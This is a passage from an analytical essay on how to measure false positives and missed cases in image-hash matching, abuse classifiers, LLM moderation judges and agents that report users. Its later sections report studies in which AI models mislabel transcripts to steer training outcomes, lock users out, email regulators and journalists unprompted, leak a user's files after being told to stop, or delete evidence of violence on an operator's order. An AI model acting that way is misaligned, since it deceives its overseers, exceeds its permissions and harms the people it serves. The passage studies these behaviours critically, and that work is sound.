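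Measuring f precisely enough is hard. Suppose the classifier flags ten of 10,000 users whom people have checked and know to be innocent. The estimate of f is 0.1%, but by chance the true value could easily lie between about 0.05% and 0.18%. That range covers almost everything in the table, from a true rate of 0.11% to an impossible one. With 1,000 false flags among a million innocent users, the uncertainty would shrink to less than 0.01 percentage points.

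*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s and f are close, because the denominator is then small. For rare conduct, the correction can fail even with a good classifier, because the flagged rate and f are both small and nearly equal.

The correction also requires all three rates to have the same unit. For OpenAI's 0.15%, the error rates would have to be per user per week. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied AI judges that look for errors by customer-facing agents. Its estimate of how many defects the judge had missed combined a sensitivity measured per error pattern with a flagged rate measured per conversation turn, so the paper treats the result only as an order of magnitude. In one batch of that study, the judge flagged nothing. Zero flags can mean that there were no cases or that the judge missed them all, and only people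 checking the material independently could tell which.

Reviewers can avoid part of the circularity by checking the flags themselves. If they judged a random sample of 1,000 flags in the example above, they would find about 333 correct ones. Multiplying that share by the flagged rate would give 0.05%, a lower limit for the true rate that doesn't require an estimate of f. Missed cases, which this limit leaves out, take much more work to find, because only about one unflagged user in 18,000 would be a real case. The method also depends on reviewers being able to recognize a real case when they read one, which is least certain when they have to judge intentions.

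### Why words predict rare acts poorly

Psychiatrists have tried for decades to predict which patients will attempt suicide or die by it, using models based on medical records, questionnaires or risk scales. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* reports that Belsher and colleagues reviewed 17 of these models and concluded that they classified people well overall, but that their accuracy for predicting a future suicide was "near zero". *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt* cites a review of models in five countries, most of which had an overall accuracy of at least 80% but an accuracy of 1% or less for predicting future events.

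The low base rate is partly responsible. If one person in 10,000 died each year, a model that flagged 80% of the people who would die and 5% of everyone else would be wrong about all but one in 625 of the people it flagged. Larger datasets do not change this. *Identifying long-term and imminent suicide predictors in a general population* cites several studies of millions of patients in which almost none of the flags were right.

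The signals are also weak. One review in the meta-analysis found that, after 50 years of research, even the best-established risk factors predicted only slightly better than chance. Another review, cited by Fanshawe and Fazel, assessed 35 prediction studies and faulted all of them for a high risk of bias or insufficient accuracy, even though its standard for the false positive rate was a lenient 50%.

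A model can be useful even when few of its flags are correct. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* describes an economic study of US primary care, which found that a safety plan and a telephone call could be worth their cost if as few as 0.07% of the flagged patients would otherwise die by suicide. Cognitive behavioral therapy, which costs more, required 0.2%. The hypothetical model above, at 0.16%, would justify the plan and call but not the therapy. A police visit can do far more harm than a telephone call to someone who needed neither.

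Recognizing a known illegal image differs from judging whether someone will act on what they write. Anyone who has the original image can compare a suspected copy with it. An innocent person's photos are unlikely to resemble the original, so a stricter match can remove false flags while losing few real copies. With text, a stricter cutoff loses real cases quickly, because people who will act and people who never will often write the same sentences. Some of the information that would separate them is not in the text, and some does not exist yet, since people change their minds.

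Errors in such a prediction are also harder to measure, because if a flag leads to help and the person survives, the record looks the same as it would after a false alarm.

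## Measure the errors of matching against known images

Published false match rates for detectors that look for copies of known abuse images range from one in 50 billion to more than one in 1,000. Much of the disagreement comes from different units and test pictures. False positive rates and sensitivity should still be easiest to measure for this kind of detection, because every photo either is or isn't a copy of a listed image.

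### How a perceptual hash works, and why unrelated images match

Computers often compare files by hashing them, or computing a short code from each file's contents. With an ordinary hash function such as MD5, changing one letter of a text or one pixel of a picture produces a different code. Two different files almost never share a code by accident, but anyone can escape detection by resizing a picture. A perceptual hash, like the one in Apple's plan, accepts a higher risk of accidental matches so that the code survives shrinking, compression or an added logo.

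Farid is a computer scientist who helped Microsoft develop PhotoDNA, which many internet companies use to find abuse images. In *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* (2021), he builds a simple perceptual hash in three steps. The first version averages the red, green and blue values over the whole picture to make a code. A photo of a welder gets the code (92, 88, 73) and a photo of a sunflower gets (155, 153, 17). Only about 16.8 million such codes exist, so many unrelated pictures must share one.

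The second version divides the picture into 36 blocks and averages the colors in each, which gives 108 numbers and about 10^260 possible codes. Unrelated pictures can still get similar codes. For example, two landscapes with blue sky above green hills will have similar averages in every block. The third version measures how sharply the picture changes between neighboring pixels, so it captures outlines and is unaffected by simple color changes.

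Software compares two codes by computing a distance between them and declares a match if the distance is below a threshold. Farid altered the photo of the welder in increasingly drastic ways and compared each version with the original. The most distorted version had a distance of 0.52, and two unrelated photos had distances of 0.60 and 0.63. In this small example, a threshold of 0.55 would separate the altered copies from the unrelated photos. With millions of photos the two groups overlap, so a higher threshold finds more altered copies but also matches more unrelated photos.

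How often unrelated pictures match therefore depends on how evenly real photographs spread over the possible codes. In *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2023) ran six functions on a million photos from Flickr. One function, which uses only the distribution of colors, assigned more than 60,000 of the photos to just three codes. Apple's NeuralHash did far better, assigning no code to more than five photos.

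NeuralHash uses a neural network to turn a photo into a list of numbers, then multiplies the list by a fixed matrix and rounds the result to 96 bits. In Apple's original design, two photos match only if all 96 bits agree, according to *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022). PhotoDNA produces a longer code of 1,152 bits and matches two photos if their codes are within some distance of each other. Microsoft has published neither the algorithm nor the distance.

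### Where the official figures come from

The figure of one in 50 billion for PhotoDNA started as a requirement. In 2008 Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid agreed that any matching technology must wrongly classify an image as child abuse no more than once in 50 billion, and must classify abuse images correctly at least 99% of the time (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026, *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*). In 2019 Farid told a committee of the US Congress that the finished product had an "expected error rate of approximately 1 in 50 billion". His testimony, *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers* (Farid, 2019), does not describe a test of that rate.

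Both uses came up in an interview on the *Safeguarding Podcast* (Fairbrother, 2021). Fairbrother read out the early requirements and remarked that they were set up to fail. Farid agreed that any one of them would have been impossible with the technology of the time. Later in the interview he said that PhotoDNA's codes were distinct "on the order of one to approximately 50 billion". In 2023 the European Commission told the EU's Parliament and Council that the false positive rate was at most one in 50 billion, "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced this number to Farid's testimony.

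Farid did not state the unit either. The number could mean one false match per 50 billion photos scanned or per 50 billion comparisons between a photo and a listed image. The two rates differ by a factor equal to the length of the list. Farid put the list at 12 codes during early testing, and it had grown to at least 80,000 by 2021. By then the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had collected more than one million codes, as Farid wrote in the charity's 2021 annual report.

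Farid estimated in his testimony that people uploaded about a billion items a day to Facebook. If PhotoDNA scanned a billion photos a day and made one error per 50 billion photos, it would produce a false match every 50 days. If it instead made one error per 50 billion comparisons and compared each photo with a list of a million images, it would produce 20,000 false matches a day.

Apple (2021) described its own test more fully in *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*. The company compared 100 million photographs that were not abuse images with codes made from NCMEC's collection. People who checked the matches found three false ones. A separate run on about 500,000 images of adult pornography produced none. Three is a small count, so by chance alone the true rate could be between about 0.6 and 9 in 100 million. When Apple chose its threshold of 30 images per account,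 it assumed a much higher false-match rate of one in a million photos. Apple did not publish the size of the list or the origin of the photos, and outsiders can't repeat the test without the list.

### A test on faces

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium, independently tested both functions and presented the results at USENIX Security, a computer security conference. They took NeuralHash from an iPhone and ran PhotoDNA with leaked code. They had no access to abuse images or to the lists, so they searched sets of ordinary pictures for different-looking pictures with matching codes. They did not alter the functions or manipulate any picture to force a match, so the collisions they found are accidental.

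The two researchers built six sets of 202,599 images each. One contained pictures without people, and another contained celebrity portraits from CelebA, a public collection that researchers often use. The other four contained the same portraits with light, medium or heavy blur, or with blur on the face only. They chose faces because these are common both in photos on phones and in abuse images, and blur because abusers may hide their faces. They judged by eye whether two colliding pictures looked alike, and counted doubtful pairs as correct matches.

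With an ideal 96-bit code, a collision becomes likely only after about 2^48 (280 trillion) images. Neither function produced a collision on the set without people. On the unblurred portraits, NeuralHash produced its first collision after about 2^16 (roughly 70,000) images and 12 colliding pairs in the whole set. Medium blur raised the number of collisions to 126, and heavy blur raised it to 270.

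The codes show why. In an ideal code, each bit is 1 for about half of all pictures, and knowing one bit reveals nothing about another. Every bit was 1 for between 35% and 65% of the pictures without people, but 30 of the 96 bits fell outside that range for unblurred faces and 61 did for heavily blurred faces. The share of bit pairs that agreed noticeably more or less often than chance would predict was 0.2% for pictures without people, 14% for unblurred faces and 48% for heavily blurred faces.

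Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel calculated that the uneven bits alone would reduce the number of images before the first collision among unblurred faces only to about 2^43.5. Most of the drop to 2^16 must therefore come from bits that vary together. Faces in similar poses give the neural network similar input, so the 96 bits contain much less than 96 bits of information about which face is shown.

Researchers tested PhotoDNA on unblurred faces at distance thresholds of 150 and 175 because an earlier study had recommended this range and reported no false matches below a distance of 200. They found one false match at the 150 threshold, with a distance of 144, and 32 at the 175 threshold, the first after about 25,000 images.

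Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all of their results and was looking for solutions. The researchers were also talking with Microsoft, and they write that their PhotoDNA results are accurate for the version now in use. Apple replaced NeuralHash on Macs around the end of 2023 without explaining why. The new version also produced 12 collisions among unblurred faces, but more than 500 with medium blur and more than 1,000 with heavy blur.

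### From collisions in a set to matches with a list

The paper's "false positive rate" can easily mislead because it grows with the size of the image set. It is the share of images that collide with at least one other image in the set, and a larger set gives each image more others to collide with. For NeuralHash and unblurred faces, it was 24 out of about 200,000 images, or 0.01%. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel project that it would be 0.06% for a million faces, 0.55% for ten million and 5.5% for 100 million.

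A company that scanned 100 million photos would compare each one with the list of known images, not with other users' photos. The chance of a false match would therefore depend on the length of the list, and the company would not get false matches for 5.5% of the photos.

The same paper provides what is needed to calculate that chance. The researchers asked how long an ideal code would be if it collided as often as the real one did, and called the answer the size of the equivalent hash. For NeuralHash on unblurred faces it is 30.7 bits. An ideal code of that length has 2^30.7, or about 1.7 billion, equally likely values, so two unrelated faces share one about once in 1.7 billion comparisons. For a list of L images and an effective length of n bits, as long as the result is small,

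**chance that one photo falsely matches the list ≈ L / 2ⁿ**

With a million listed images, the formula gives a false match rate of one million divided by 1.7 billion, or about one photo in 1,700 (0.06%). That is roughly 20,000 times the rate Apple measured and nearly 600 times the worst case it assumed. The next table applies the formula to all the sets with collisions. The shares of missed matches in the last column are the researchers' figures.

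| Function and pictures | Images in a false collision, of 202,599 | Effective length in bits | Chance that one photo falsely matches a list of a million | Missed matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeuralHash, no blur | 24 | 30.7 | 0.06% | 65% |
| NeuralHash, light blur | 25 | 30.6 | 0.06% | 66% |
| NeuralHash, face blurred | 12 | 31.9 | 0.03% | 77% |
| NeuralHash, medium blur | 260 | 27.2 | 0.65% | 58% |
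| NeuralHash, heavy blur | 588 | 26.0 | 1.5% | 47% |
| PhotoDNA, threshold 150 | 2 | 34.2 | 0.005% | 24% |
| PhotoDNA, threshold 175 | 64 | 29.2 | 0.16% | 18% |

The fourth column assumes that the scanned photo and all the listed images are CelebA-style portraits, blurred to the same degree. This is a worst case that no real photo library or list would match.

The conversion also changes how PhotoDNA compares with its official figure. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that the function misses the 2008 requirement by many orders of magnitude, and the requirement's reference to misclassifying an image supports reading it as a rate per photo. But at a threshold of 150, PhotoDNA's effective length of 34.2 bits means one false match in about 20 billion comparisons, even among faces. If Farid meant one in 50 billion comparisons, that is within a factor of three of the requirement. The estimate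 is based on a single colliding pair, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 3.5 billion comparisons to one in 800 billion. At a threshold of 175, false matches are about 80 times as frequent as one in 50 billion comparisons, which is too large a gap to be due to chance.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on which false match rate is used. In the invented population used earlier, one photo in 100,000 was illegal. Suppose that every illegal photo is a copy of a listed image and that NeuralHash finds 35% of them. With Apple's measured false match rate, about 99% of matching photos would be illegal. With the rate for faces, only 0.6% would be. For PhotoDNA at a threshold of 150, which finds 76% of copies, the share would be 13%. These shares are for single photos, before any account threshold or human review.

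### Why the two measurements differ

Apple compared a varied collection of photographs with a list of abuse images, while Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel compared portraits with other portraits from CelebA. That collection is unusually uniform, consisting mostly of celebrities looking toward the camera, cropped to center the face. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe it as narrow, note that more than 70% of the pictures show white people, and present their study as a starting point. They think error rates may be somewhat lower for real abuse images. They also cite Meta's reported false positive rate of 0.12% after appeals, though that figure covers a whole programme with human reviewers, not just a hash function.

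Both measurements could be correct. Suppose, with invented shares, that 1% of the photos on people's phones and 1% of the images on a million-image list are portraits like those in CelebA, and that no other kind of picture ever matches falsely. Each portrait on a phone could then falsely match any of 10,000 portraits on the list, so its chance of a false match is about one in 170,000. Averaged over all photos, the rate is about six in 100 million, which is compatible with Apple's three false matches. If portraits made up 10% of both the photos and the list, the rate would be about 570 in 100 million, which is too high to fit Apple's result if its list was that long.

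On these assumptions, the average rate would be a poor guide to individual users' rates. Someone who photographs mostly landscapes would have almost no false matches, while a portrait photographer's rate would be 100 times the average. The average also would not show differences between groups of people if NeuralHash separates some faces less well than others. CelebA contains too few people outside its dominant group to test this properly.

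Apple found no false matches in its run on 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults, which suggests a rate of at most about one in 170,000 pictures. If those pictures had collided with listed images as often as the celebrity portraits collided with one another, Apple would have found nearly 300 false matches with a list of a million. Such pictures show people and skin, so that general resemblance does not seem enough to cause many collisions. The similar framing of the portraits probably matters more.

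The Belgian set without people gives only limited support to Apple's figure. It contained no collisions, but its 202,599 images form only about 20 billion pairs, so the true rate could still be one in seven billion pairs. Against a million-image list, that rate would mean one false match in about 7,000 photos, thousands of times Apple's figure. The Flickr test has a similar limit. McKeown and Buchanan compared about 50 million random pairs, and the closest two NeuralHash codes differed in five of their 96 bits. This is reassuring, but 50 million comparisons are equivalent to checking only about 50 photos against a million-image list.

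### Missed matches

The Belgian researchers also measured the opposite error. CelebA contains at least 4,629 images that duplicate or closely resemble another, and these should match. At a threshold of 150, PhotoDNA missed 24% of them, and at 175 it missed 18%. The earlier study had put the share of missed copies in this range below 1%. NeuralHash missed 65% among unblurred faces, and between 47% and 77% across the sets with blur. (Recalculating the NeuralHash figures with 4,629 images in the denominator gives 50% to 78%, a difference too small to matter here.)

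These shares probably overstate how often the functions would miss a straightforward copy. The researchers' examples of similar images include identical pictures, pictures with a different color filter, and pictures of the same person in a very close pose. The last kind seem to be separate photographs, which a function meant to find copies does not need to match. The paper does not report how many misses were of each kind.

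The figures for NeuralHash also depend on exact matching, because Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted two codes as a match only if all 96 bits agreed. They believe that Apple's documents allow near matches, which would lower the number of misses. But *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing* describes the original design as exact, and Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) says that visually similar images should get the same code. If exact matching is the right reading, the study measured NeuralHash the way Apple meant to use it.

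Allowing near matches would add false matches. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing* tested NeuralHash with a looser rule that let up to a tenth of the bits differ, and 1% of harmless images matched. PhotoDNA has the same trade-off. Raising its threshold from 150 to 175 reduced misses by about a quarter and multiplied false collisions by 32.

Forsyth (2021), an expert whom Apple asked to assess the system, had also expected misses. After Apple showed him its experimental results, he called the false positive rate low and the false negative rate "moderate" in *Apple's CSAM detection technology*, but he published neither number. He still thought the system was nearly certain to catch anyone who stored many known images, since each image is another chance for a match.

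A sensible estimate uses a range for sensitivity per copied image. The face study suggests 76% to 82% for PhotoDNA and 23% to 53% for NeuralHash, though both ranges may be too low for plain copies. These figures don't apply to new images, which have no code on the list.

### A test that would settle the question

The quickest test of the explanation would be to run the 202,599 celebrity portraits against the real list. If the portraits collided with the listed images as often as they collide with one another, NeuralHash would produce about 116 false matches against a list of a million images. At Apple's measured rate, it would almost certainly produce none. A result in between would show how much of the list resembles portraits.

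That test would explain the gap but would not give the error rate for ordinary users. Measuring that rate would require running the functions on several hundred million photos from typical phones, because at three errors per 100 million, 330 million photos would produce only about ten. The sample should include enough family pictures of children to report their error rate separately. These pictures may be closer in composition to the listed images than celebrity portraits or landscapes are, and neither Apple nor the Belgian researchers published a result for them.

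The testers would measure missed matches by altering copies of listed images in common ways and counting how many still match. McKeown and Buchanan used seven such changes, including compression, a border, a 5% crop on each side and a watermark. A test report would also have to state the length of the list and the distance threshold, because neither error rate means much without them.

Few organizations could run such a test. According to Apple, NCMEC is the only non-governmental organization in the United States that may legally possess the images. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organizations with access to abuse material for help, but none had agreed when they submitted their paper. They argue that the design and testing of these functions should be public, since companies already rely on them.

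The people checking the matches would also need to ask whether each listed image belongs on the list. The UK regulator's *Perceptual hashing technology* (Ofcom) mentions the need to trust databases that outsiders may find hard to examine. Farid told Fairbrother that human moderators had checked every image in the first PhotoDNA database three times, and that all of them showed children under 12. Apple's security review still allowed for the possibility that innocent images could be on the list, either by mistake or through the coercion Apple's critics feared. Every copy of such an image would match correctly, so a test that counted only collisions between different pictures would record no error.

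## Measure the errors of models that judge new content

New photos and messages aren't on any list of known material, so software that looks for crimes in them has to judge what they show or mean. Classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples, and language models can do it by applying a written policy. Some agents have decided on their own that what they read should be reported to the authorities. Developers usually publish test scores for these systems, but a score has to be converted before it can be used to draw conclusions about a whole population.

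### From a benchmark to a population

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items for which people have already settled the right answers. Suppose half the items in a benchmark are real cases and a classifier reaches 95% precision, meaning that 95% of its flags are right. It then makes 19 correct flags for each false one, so the odds that a flag is right are 19 to 1. Before the classifier looked at anything, the odds that an item was a real case were 1 to 1, so the classifier has multiplied the odds by 19. That factor always equals the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, which gives a shorter form of Bayes' theorem:

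**odds that a flag is right = odds that an item is a real case × s / f**

Statisticians call s / f the positive likelihood ratio. It stays the same in a new population if both error rates do, but the odds of a real case are different. With one real case per 1,000 items, those odds are 1 to 999. Multiplying them by a likelihood ratio of 19 gives 0.019 to 1, so fewer than 2% of the flags are right.

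| Precision on a benchmark with half real cases | One real case in 100 | One in 1,000 | One in 10,000 | One in 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 16% | 1.9% | 0.19% | 0.019% |
| 99% | 50% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

If real cases don't make up half of a benchmark, the odds that a flag is right have to be divided by the odds that a benchmark item is real. For example, 95% precision on a set where a tenth of the items are real gives a likelihood ratio of 19 ÷ (1/9), or 171. At a base rate of one real case in 1,000, about 15% of flags would then be right, compared with 2% if the same precision came from a balanced set. A precision figure published without the test set's mix therefore can't be converted to another base rate.

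A classifier that makes no false flags on n innocent items could still have an actual false positive rate as high as about 3/n (the rule of three). A perfect score on 1,000 innocent items is compatible with a rate of 0.3%. At that rate, if one item in 100,000 were a real case, only about one flag in 300 would be right. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 innocent items without a single error. Few benchmarks are close to that size, but innocent material is easy to collect, so testers could add it without finding more real cases.

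They would also have to choose which innocent items to add. Almost any abuse classifier would look good if those items were landscapes and receipts. A classifier is likely to make most of its mistakes on pictures like the ones parents take of their children in the bath, or sometimes of a rash to show a doctor.

### Classifiers for new images and for grooming

A trained classifier scores each item, and its developer picks the cutoff above which an item is flagged. In 2022 the European Commission's impact assessment for its proposed law on child sexual abuse online gave figures for one setting of Thorn's classifier for new images, which OpenAI also uses. At that setting, 99.9% of the images it flagged were abuse images, and it found 80% of the abuse images in the data.

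These figures are much better than any in the polygraph review, but they aren't enough to determine the false positive rate, which also depends on the share of abuse images in the test data. The next table shows the false positive rate for three possible shares, and what each rate would mean in the invented population used earlier, where one photo in 100,000 is illegal.

| Abuse images in the test data | False positive rate per photo | Share of flags that are right at one illegal photo in 100,000 |
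| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | one in 1,250 | 1% |
| 10% | one in 11,000 | 8% |
| 1% | one in 124,000 | 50% |

The same two published figures could therefore describe a classifier whose flags are nearly all wrong on ordinary phones or one whose flags are right half the time. Even the last row assumes that the innocent photos in the test were as hard to classify as those on real phones.

For grooming, in which an adult builds a child's trust in order to abuse the child, the same assessment cited a Microsoft tool that scans conversations. Microsoft reported an accuracy of 88%, which the Commission explained as meaning that reviewers would dismiss about 12 of every 100 flagged conversations. The figure is therefore the share of flags that are right on Microsoft's own services, and it doesn't measure how many grooming conversations the tool missed. It would also change in a population where grooming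 was more or less common. If the tool kept its error rates and grooming were a tenth as common among the conversations it scanned, 42% of its flags would be right. If grooming were a hundredth as common, 7% would be. The base rate would probably be much lower across everyone's private messages, most of them between adults who know each other, than on a service where strangers meet.

### Language models that apply a written policy

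A classifier infers its rule from examples rather than from a written policy, so changing the rule means collecting new examples and retraining. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the open model mentioned earlier, takes the written policy as input each time it judges content, so a developer can change the rule by editing the text. OpenAI developed this approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. An error by such a model is therefore a disagreement with the experts about what the policy covers.

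OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports three tests. In an internal test, each model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the experts on all of them. Both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard beat the much larger gpt-5-thinking on this test. On a 2022 set of moderation examples, gpt-oss-safeguard was slightly ahead of the other models, and on ToxicChat, a public set of messages to a chatbot, it was slightly behind two of them. These results rank the models, but accuracy across several policies together doesn't give a sensitivity or a false positive rate.

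ToxicChat is closer to real traffic than a balanced dataset, since only about 7% of its messages are toxic. Suppose a model finds 80% of the toxic messages and 80% of its flags are correct, which would be a respectable score. Its false positive rate is then about 1.5%. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thoughts. If a model screened for those signs with the same error rates, fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct.

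OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than a model reasoning from the policy, and that the reasoning takes a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of all the computing in some launches. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore first runs small, fast classifiers tuned for high sensitivity, and uses Safety Reasoner only on the content they flag. It also often starts with strict policies when it launches a model and adjusts them later, which changes both error rates.

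One published false positive rate for a language model comes from a different task, watching other AI agents for sabotage. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the safety report released with the models, describes a Claude model that did this. The testers set its cutoff so that it flagged about 1% of harmless transcripts. That rate is sensible for a laboratory whose staff can read the flagged transcripts. On people's phones, if the model caught every real case and one transcript in 1,000 were a real case, 9% of flags would be right.

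Even a well-measured error rate can change when a model knows what will happen to the people or models it judges. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, asked language models to judge 18 transcripts in which an AI had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt said that transcripts with this label would serve as examples of what future models should not do, five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of their calls. When the prompt said this about the "compliant" label instead, Claude Opus 4.8's rate of wrong labels on the same transcripts fell from 74% to 3%. In some of their written reasoning, judges acknowledged the refusal and then rejected the correct label because of its consequences.

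Models from other companies mislabelled between 1% and 14% of calls. The comparison is not quite fair to Claude, since Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" cut Claude Mythos Preview's error rate from 86% to 7%, but the model then gave no usable label in three quarters of its calls, mostly because it refused. A model screening users might likewise withhold a flag if it knew that flagging would lead to a police visit, or flag more readily if it thought a child was in danger. A test of its error rates would therefore have to use the same instructions, including any description of the consequences. "Non-compliant" was also the correct label for every transcript in the experiment, so the experiment measured only missed flags, and a judge that gave every transcript that label would have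 scored perfectly.

### Agents that report on their own initiative

In tests of agents described in the same system card, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 frequently took bold action when its users were engaged in serious wrongdoing and it had command-line access and instructions such as "take initiative". This included locking users out of systems and sending mass emails to journalists and law enforcement. In one simulated pharmaceutical company, a person asked a simple question loosely related to the company's files. The model found evidence of falsified drug-trial data and, before the person could reply, emailed two federal offices, copying in the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower address and the newsroom ProPublica.

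Anthropic used a classifier to look through 414 simulated conversations per model for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly asked for, a category much broader than reporting. It found 58 for Claude Opus 4, or 14%, and between 36 and 45 for three other Claude models. Anthropic warned that the absolute numbers depend on a largely arbitrary choice of scenarios. They therefore can't serve as a rate per user, but they can still be used to compare models.

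Theo Browne, a software developer, turned the pharmaceutical scenario into a test called SnitchBench. The model works as an internal logging tool at a fictional company, Veridian Healthcare, and reads four increasingly damning documents about hidden deaths in a drug trial. It gets either a "tame" prompt or a "bold" one, which adds that it should act boldly in service of its values and follow its conscience. It can either send emails or use a command line. According to Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds*, each model goes through every combination 20 times, and a second AI model reads the logs and counts only attempts to contact government agencies or the press.

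*How often do LLMs snitch?* (Willison, 2025) reports that, with the bold prompt and an email tool, the nine models first tested contacted the government in 77.8% of runs and the press in 18.9%. Four of the models contacted the government in every run, while OpenAI's o4-mini did so in just over a quarter. Small changes to the set-up had large effects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contacted the government in 80% of runs with an email tool but never with a command line instead. Grok 4, tested later, emailed the government in all 20 runs even with the tame prompt.

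Willison also gave the documents to three models himself, once each. Claude Opus 4 emailed two federal offices and DeepSeek-R1 emailed the drug regulator, ProPublica and the *Wall Street Journal*, but o4-mini emailed only the company's own compliance officer and general counsel. Claude's email mentioned at least 12 deaths and o4-mini's mentioned seven, perhaps because the documents give successive counts. A report can be justified and still contain wrong details, which a yes-or-no score would not detect.

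Every SnitchBench document is incriminating, so the 77.8% is a sensitivity, measured for one crime under one prompt, and the test has no false positive rate. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, a paper from the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, describes its scenarios as staged misconduct, so it has no false positive rate either. It found that reporting varied widely between families of models. Agents reported less often when their task was more complex, and when they had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow. They reported substantially more often when told to act morally. On these findings, a phone assistant with many tools and a specific errand would report less often than an agent with an email program and an instruction to act morally.

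*What can be learned from scary demos* describes a short research project that tried to make SnitchBench look more like ordinary use. The project removed the sentences telling the model that nobody would monitor its outputs, merged its two tools into one, and cut a line that left the use of tools up to the model. After these changes, the reporting disappeared. When asked, all the models recognized the original prompts as tests. The write-up concludes that an agent would report someone in this way only through extremely unlikely coincidences, and suggests that models do it because the set-up points so strongly to that ending. However, the project stopped conversations after four turns, which by its own estimate may have missed up to half of the reports.

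Rare coincidences could still matter if enough people use an agent. If one user in a million met such a situation each year, there would be 1,000 cases a year among a billion users. That rate would be indistinguishable from zero in a handful of test runs.

#### Innocent look-alikes

The clearest evidence on false alarms comes from Petri, a tool from Anthropic in which one AI model invents scenarios for another and plays the people and software in them. The testers placed models in fictional organizations, gave them routine work such as summarizing documents, and hid signs of wrongdoing among the files. In some versions the supposed misdeed was plainly harmless, such as releasing clean water into the sea or sweetening candy with sugar. Models sometimes tried to report it anyway. Anthropic interpreted this as a sign that they may follow familiar story patterns more than any consistent drive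 to prevent harm.

Anthropic then ran seven models through five versions of the scenario and scored their reporting from 0 to 1. In the original version, Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.8 and GPT-5 about 0.25. Every model's score was lowest or nearly lowest when the instructions gave it little freedom to act. Removing the wrongdoing also lowered scores, but by smaller and more varied amounts. The wording of the instructions therefore affected reporting more than the presence of wrongdoing did, whereas in a good detector the wrongdoing would matter far more.

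*Why did my model do that* reports a related result for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When asked to improve an email to investors for a company involved in surveillance, the model took steps such as adding its concerns to the email in 65% of cases. It still did so in 35% of cases after the researchers removed the ethically troubling content. Other reasons for concern may have remained, including doubts about the company's legality, so the 35% isn't a false positive rate either.

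For an agent on a phone, the false positive rate per person is roughly the share of innocent people who have something that looks like evidence, multiplied by the share of those people the agent reports. If one innocent person in 1,000 has such evidence in a given year and the agent reports 5% of them (both values are invented), the false positive rate is one in 20,000. If one person in 100,000 is a real case and the agent reports 78% of real cases, as in SnitchBench, 13% of its reports are correct. If the agent instead reported innocent people with such evidence at half the rate of real cases, which the Petri scores do not rule out, 2% of its reports would be correct.

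Neither of the two invented numbers has a published estimate. Estimating the first would require a survey of what people keep on their phones. Petri-style tests could estimate the second if they used realistic novels, jokes and true-crime notes instead of candy.

#### Agents that stay silent or help

Missed cases are easier to study, and they are common. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) had 16 models monitor employees' messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm, with instructions to obey the chief executive and protect profits. An employee finds fraud, confronts the executive and writes from the basement that he is stuck and bleeding. The executive says the employee has been "taken care of" and orders the model to delete his messages.

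Each of the 16 models went through the scene ten times. In 105 of the 160 runs the model deleted the evidence, and in 85 of these it openly discussed the fraud or violence in its reasoning. In 39 runs it refused or did nothing. In only 16 runs, or 10%, did it try to get help from colleagues or the police. Rivasseau gave the models no direct way to call the police, and they had orders to serve the firm, so the 10% is not the sensitivity of an agent set up to report. The models also differed too much for an average to describe any of them. Twelve deleted evidence at least once, and Mistral's model did so every time, while GPT-5.2 tried to get help every time. The scene has no innocent version, such as one in which the employee had merely gone home early.

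In the scenario closest to an on-device agent, Lynch and colleagues put GPT-5.5 on the laptop of a fictional founder who is closing his company. The founder has paid himself $35,000 and wants investors to receive a notice that leaves this out. In some runs GPT-5.5 helped him and edited the records, in others it noticed the problem and refused, and in a few it acted against him. In one of these few, it sent facts from his files to the lawyer handling the closure, and later warned investors not to rely on the notice, although he had told it to stop. The agent reported its user from his own machine, though not to the police. Lynch and colleagues published how often each of 13 models tampered with the records, which ranged from none of 20 runs to all 20, but they published no rate for the leaks.

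They did publish one in another scenario, about misreported safety results at an AI company. Models sent confidential material outside in nine of 260 runs, three of them by Claude Opus 4.7. Six models never did so, but with only 20 runs each, their true rates could be as high as 16%. The researchers had also repeatedly adjusted their scenarios to find failures in particular models, so a low rate may partly reflect which models they targeted.

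Developers count such reports as failures even when the user is guilty. The OpenAI Model Spec, the company's rules for its models, forbids a model from "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality"; the model should refuse to help instead. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should likewise prefer to raise concerns or decline to continue. Training models to follow these rules lowers both their false positive rate and their sensitivity. A developer who wanted an agent to report users would be starting with models that companies are trying to train not to.

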